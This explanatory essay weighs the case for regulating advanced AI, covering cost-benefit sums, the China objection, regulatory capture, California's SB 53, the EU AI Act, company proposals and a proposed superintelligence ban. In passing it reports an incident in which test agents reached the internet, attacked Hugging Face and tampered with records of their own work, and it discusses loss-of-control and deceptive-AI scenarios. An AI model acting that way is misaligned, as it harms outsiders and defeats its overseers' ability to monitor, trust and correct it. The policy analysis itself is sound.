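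*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that almost everyone wrongly treats the warnings as either correct or dishonest, when they are sincere, mistaken and bad for AI safety. The paper describes AI as amplifying existing dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks, for which governments were badly prepared long before chatbots. It cites a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments didn't spend the money, although the case for spending it didn't depend on believing in superintelligence. This somewhat weakens the charge that the warnings distract from other risks, because governments were neglecting well-documented risks before talk of AI extinction became common.

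## Whether the risk to the public justifies oversight

Governments regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is. They usually justify this with some combination of five facts: the product can harm people who never chose to use it, the harm can be severe, people can't undo it, the maker knows more about the danger than the public does, and careful makers are at a competitive disadvantage. All five apply to advanced AI to some extent, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

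### The usual grounds for safety rules

In July 2026, the agents in OpenAI's test harmed an outsider by attacking Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Outsiders can sue, which gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of what it owns. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so it has the same financial reason to prevent $2 trillion of damage as $200 trillion. Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that liability isn't enough by itself. He also thinks companies should stay liable for careless harm even when they comply with safety rules. The blogger Zvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

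The severity of the harm is less certain. The July agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and nobody has observed the events in the later steps of the takeover argument. But an AI model could cause severe harm without a takeover, for example by following a user's request to help make a biological weapon.

Irreversibility matters most for the timing of rules. In *Society Is Not Software*, Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass recalls a senior government adviser who wanted to let AI spread first and then pass laws against specific harms as they appeared. Companies fix software this way, and it is a sensible way to deal with an unfair score in a call centre. Littlejohn replies with Edmund Burke's argument that breaking something is much easier than putting it back together, so the innovator should bear the burden of proof. His reply is strongest for loss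 of control, because nobody could repair it.

The best-documented reason for oversight is that AI companies know more about their systems than the public does. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents reaching the internet in late May, but outsiders learned this only after the attack. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, suggests that Congress should make company staff say under oath which models they are training and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish.

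The companies' own statements are evidence that competition penalizes caution. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that pausing work on the company's most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Both companies look better if their caution seems to put them at a disadvantage. But their position resembles that of the two lenders who each gain by dropping human review, and a rule that covers every competitor would remove much of the penalty for being careful.

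Three of the five grounds apply just as well to decisions delegated to machines today. Robodebt's victims never chose the scheme, couriers can't see how the dispatch software works, and a platform that pays for waiting time may lose business to one that doesn't. The harm is usually smaller and easier to reverse, which is a reason to make the rules lighter but not to do without them.

### A break-even sum

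Suppose oversight costs C a year, including what companies spend to comply with it. If it reduces the chance of a loss of size L, it pays for itself when it cuts the yearly probability of that loss by more than

C / L

For the death of everyone in the United States, L is enormous. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023. Economists derive such figures largely from the extra pay that people want for slightly riskier jobs. At $13 million each, 340 million lives come to about $4.4 quadrillion. Oversight costing $10 billion a year would have to cut the yearly probability by

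$10 billion / $4.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.0000023

or about 2 in a million. Smaller losses give very different answers.

| Loss | Size | What $10 billion a year would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A large accident | $1 billion | Ten a year |
| The damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise | $1 trillion | One a century |
| The death of everyone in the United States | $4.4 quadrillion | One in about 440,000 years |

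Ten billion dollars would pay for a very large regulator, given that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends roughly $1 billion a year. To break even on a budget like the Commission's, oversight would have to prevent one $1 billion accident every year, so someone who expects only accidents of this size should want it to be cheap and well targeted. Someone who takes extinction seriously can justify almost any budget this way, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the calculation.

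One problem is that the $13 million figure comes from small, familiar risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines a similar calculation about the fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. It discusses Judge Richard Posner's conjecture that when risks become tiny, people's willingness to pay falls faster than the probability of death, until they demand nothing for bearing the risk. If so, $13 million is too high a figure to use for a risk of 2 in a million. *The Black Hole Case* rejects this adjustment because a life doesn't become less valuable when the chance of losing it is small. It also points out that counting future lives would make the loss much larger.

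The calculation also doesn't show whether the risk is large enough to justify the spending. If the yearly chance of extinction from AI were one in a million, even perfect oversight would not be worth $10 billion. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance at 0.38% by 2100, which is about one in 20,000 a year if spread evenly. On that estimate, oversight would have to remove only about 5% of the risk to be worth the money. The estimate is a sceptical one, but nobody can check whether it is right.

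### Delayed cures and failed oversight

The biggest drawback of oversight may be that people have to wait longer for the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Suppose AI will one day cure cancer, which kills about 600,000 Americans a year, and oversight delays the cure by a month. About 50,000 people die who would have lived. By the same reasoning as before, this delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of everyone's death by

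50,000 / 340 million ≈ 0.015%

That is about 65 times the cut needed to cover a $10 billion budget. The $13 million value of a life cancels out, so changing it wouldn't affect the result. The comparison somewhat understates the case for oversight, since extinction would cost most people more years of life than cancer does, and a rule about training new models need not delay medical research with existing ones. But counting only the regulator's budget leaves out what could be most of the cost.

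The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks in a set of slides how much risk people should accept for AI that brings much faster growth but might kill everyone. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, they should accept a 33% risk. If each doubling is worth less than the last, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. But it rises to about 25% if the AI also halves death rates, because people care about their total risk of dying, whether from AI or from cancer. A large part of the disagreement over slowing down AI may therefore come from different expectations of how much it will improve medicine.

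Delay could even increase the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites research in which faster technological progress slightly reduces existential risk, because it brings safety sooner. This depends on safety research keeping up, and Amodei says it no longer is.

Oversight can also fail. If a programme has a one in ten chance of working, it must reduce the risk ten times as much when it does work to justify its cost, or by about 23 in a million for the $10 billion regulator. It could even increase the risk by giving people false confidence, as Green warned about human reviewers, and then it wouldn't be worth having even if it were free.

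### How much spending could the risk justify?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI with Covid-19. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and notes that many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

Jones's basic calculation uses a value of $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. His fuller model also accounts for how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile, even without counting future generations. In the United States that would be roughly $300 billion a year, or 30 times the budget in the break-even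 sum.

The answer depends on the assumptions. Klement, in *preventing the terminator scenario*, reports that Jones's model still supports spending 5.9% of GDP if the measures cut the risk by only 20%, instead of half. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption each year, even on estimates of the risk as low as LeCun's. But that calculation assumes the money would guarantee a good outcome, and no available measure offers that certainty.

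These figures show how much an effective remedy would be worth, but not whether one exists. They therefore don't justify spending that much on a measure just because someone says it would work. Much of the money would also probably go to technical research, not regulators.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case against extraordinary measures in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and other organisations where mistakes are dangerous adopt new methods slowly, so people should have time to learn from failures.

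Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that control depends on getting an AI system's goals exactly right. Engineers keep other unreliable things safe with monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs. A system that took its instructions far too literally would fail at small jobs long before anybody trusted it with an important one, and its maker would lose customers. They consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. If governments acted on these estimates by restricting who may build powerful AI, a few companies would control it, and a failure at one of them would do more damage. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and disease, so that people can cope with failures from any source.

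The July attack weakens the argument about slow adoption, because it happened during a test, before any customer had adopted the model. Slow adoption protects people from AI in hospitals and banks but gives much less protection against what happens while a company is developing a model. The argument about early failures also assumes that a system's faults will show up in small jobs, which may not be true of a system that behaves well until it is able to misbehave. On the other hand, turning on the ordinary safeguards that OpenAI had left off greatly reduced the model's tendency to break in, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

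Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology is compatible with oversight, since aircraft are a normal technology and have a regulator. They support measures that help people learn about risks, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also argue that if AI is normal, then inequality, worse working conditions and mass surveillance matter more than takeover. Someone persuaded by them should want stronger rules for the courier's dispatch app and be more hesitant about a ban on superintelligence.

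### China and the cost of slowing down

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would not stifle AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. He also argues that China could catch up if the United States adopts strict rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

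This is a serious objection. An American law binds companies in America, so foreign companies, over which American voters have no influence, could still build the same dangerous systems a little later. The American lead is also quite small. Mathur puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If a rule delayed American companies by three months a year and Chinese companies did not slow down, the gap would close in two to four years.

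Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He wants the US government to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and do more to stop model theft. American companies could then be careful without falling behind. This would work only if smugglers and Chinese chipmakers don't replace the blocked chips. Wiblin thinks China may already be able to steal American companies' trained models. If he is right, racing ahead also gives China better models, and a rule requiring companies to secure their models would protect the American lead.

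The objection is also weaker for loss of control than for other dangers. A country gains little by being the first to build a system that nobody can control, so China has a reason to be careful too. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, though a hotline is much less than an agreement that both sides could verify.

### Who writes the rules?

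Companies that ask for regulation may hope to write it themselves, which raises the fear of regulatory capture, where an industry bends the rules or the regulator to its own advantage. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, thinks Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese models through "barriers which they will define", according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay, and had raised $81.3 billion.

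People who want stricter rules have a similar fear. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October a leaked bill from Anthropic angered safety advocates, who said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Desai fears rules that would keep competitors out, while these advocates feared the bill would be too lenient on Anthropic. A law that required expensive paperwork but never stopped a dangerous model could do both.

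A regulator strong enough to resist the companies could also be abused. If officials can decide who may train the most powerful models, a president could use that power against companies he dislikes or keep the best systems for the state. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* opposes concentrating power in a few governments or a few companies.

The usual proposals for limiting regulatory capture are to exempt small developers, publish the tests, let courts review decisions and divide authority among several bodies. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas, which would make it harder for a company to escape all regulation by capturing one agency. These measures would not remove the risk of capture entirely, but that risk is not a reason to prefer the present arrangement, in which companies largely write their own rules.

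### Reports, audits and the EU's powers

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, and all developers the law covers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

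SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
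- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition covers a sudden loss of control but not gradual disempowerment, which isn't a single incident. Each of the 737 MAX crashes killed more than 50 people, but MCAS was not a frontier model. It is also unclear whether the July attack would be reportable. The law's list of reportable incidents includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the attack caused neither. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue over whether the model's tampering with records of its own work qualifies.

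A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents with the attack. Audits could help by having someone else look, which is the approach Illinois takes in its bill SB 315. An auditor who read OpenAI's records in June might have asked what the company had done about the warning signs in May, but one who checked only whether OpenAI had a policy on such events could have approved the company without finding anything.

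Zvi doubts that audits will have much effect unless the law specifies who does them and what counts as passing. He thinks a company could easily game a risk report, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 alongside the one it already had. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, would be harder to mislead. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them, but Zvi says the access has fallen short of what was promised because companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

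The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With these powers, the Commission could catch a dangerous model before many Europeans use it. The powers are less suited to an accident during training in California, and the Commission may not decide quickly, given its slow progress against TikTok.

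In September, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord with Trump that commits them to internal and external auditors. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". In June, he had also created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. These arrangements may help a careful company learn something useful, but they don't stop a careless one from leaving when an auditor finds a problem.

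### The companies' proposals of 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI published their proposals within hours of each other. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out Amodei's five principles for American law:

- Companies would assess risks before they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
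- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Regulators could block a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards.

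These rules would apply before a model reached the public, so they could have covered the July test. Neither SB 53 nor the accord includes the power to block training or internal use.

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Even in an intelligence explosion, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of AI a year, and a 60-day wait about six. People would have some time to examine each model before it helped build its successor. A company might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable". Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

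Critics doubt that regulators could enforce the last principle. Desai points out that regulators can't block models above a threshold without a way to measure their capabilities, and that Amodei concedes such measures are still being developed. Two weeks before the essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what "pacing" meant in practice. Amodei's list answers part of this complaint but leaves the hardest part unanswered.

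OpenAI has suggested a measure. It wants evolving limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, and proof of sufficient safeguards before a company passes each threshold. It would measure progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the n words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

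(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, a model that gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each word from four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

Calculating perplexity takes little computing power, and companies can compare scores if they use the same text and count words in the same way. But a company could lower its model's score by training on the test text. And if two models had the same score, one could still be much more dangerous than the other because it had been trained much more on hacking or given more tools. Perplexity may therefore work better as a warning that a model needs closer testing than as the limit itself.

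OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model. This is sensible because Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it. Until someone fills these gaps, the proposal is mainly a request for oversight.

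### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies could be forced to dissolve, a penalty the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".

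A pause is the only measure here designed to stop anyone from building a superintelligent system. If the takeover argument is right, that is a great advantage, because every other measure depends on somebody noticing a dangerous system while people can still control it. A pause would also delay the benefits longest, so the case for it depends more on the probability of catastrophe than the case for any other measure does.

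The bill's definition of superintelligence would cause difficulties because published descriptions of it differ. The sponsors' statement, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a broader summary, which covers systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company could plausibly argue that its current model falls outside the sponsors' wording, but this would be harder to argue under the summary's. Developers need to know which applies because the penalty is 20 years in prison.

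A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue. The bill addresses this by making international agreements and export controls part of US policy, but other governments would have to agree.

### Which measures reach today's delegation?

None of these measures would get the courier paid for waiting. Dispatch software takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a benefits agency could repeat Robodebt using only a spreadsheet. The laws that cover this kind of delegation are the European and Californian ones on platform work, automated dismissal and human review. The EU's rules for general-purpose models could help indirectly, because they require providers to give technical information to businesses that build on their models. An agency that used such a model to decide claims might then find it easier to explain its decisions.

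Some companies have argued that only the most powerful AI systems need special oversight. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international body to inspect such systems, but opposed requiring licences or audits below a high capability threshold. It likened the risks of AI systems at the time to those of other internet technologies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected that a threshold leaves out everything the company already sells, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Vox also reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI rules while publicly calling for regulation.

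A threshold is reasonable for rules about takeover, since it would be pointless to check a dispatch app for signs that it might seize power. But it becomes a way to avoid regulation if legislators pass no other rules. They can justify other rules without a forecast about superintelligence. Suppose Australia spent A$20 million a year on auditing automated decisions. The Robodebt settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2026 awarded A$475 million in compensation, so the audits would pay for themselves if they prevented one such scheme about every 24 years. The A$475 million excludes earlier compensation and any value for the lives lost.

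### What voters want and what Congress could pass

The American public doesn't seem to see keeping AI under human control and protecting workers as competing goals. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to do each. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

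The polls differ on how partisan the issue is. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap in a poll that ended on 1 June, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly. Some Republicans may have changed their minds as Trump spoke out against slowing down, but the polls also used different wording and methods.

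Voters agree much less about who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Another Fox News poll, from January 2026, found that only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Still, polls show that a government that regulated AI would have public support, at least until people learned what they would have to give up. Polls can't show how large the risk is, since most respondents know no more about it than anyone else outside the AI companies.

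Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Wiblin gives them at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats.

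Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but that overriding a veto would be very hard. He expects the most support for protecting models from theft and tightening export controls, and possibly for whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" that let a company stop its own systems. Congress could also attach such measures to bills that a president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. CityNews reports that lawmakers have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones. Their decision would determine whether laws like SB 53 survive.

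Apart from kill switches, most of the measures on Wiblin's list would help the government learn about dangerous models or keep them from China, but would not let a regulator stop one. The Sanders-Casar bill would give a regulator that power, but it has little chance of passing. Wiblin thinks it would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack to change Trump's mind or produce the votes to override him.
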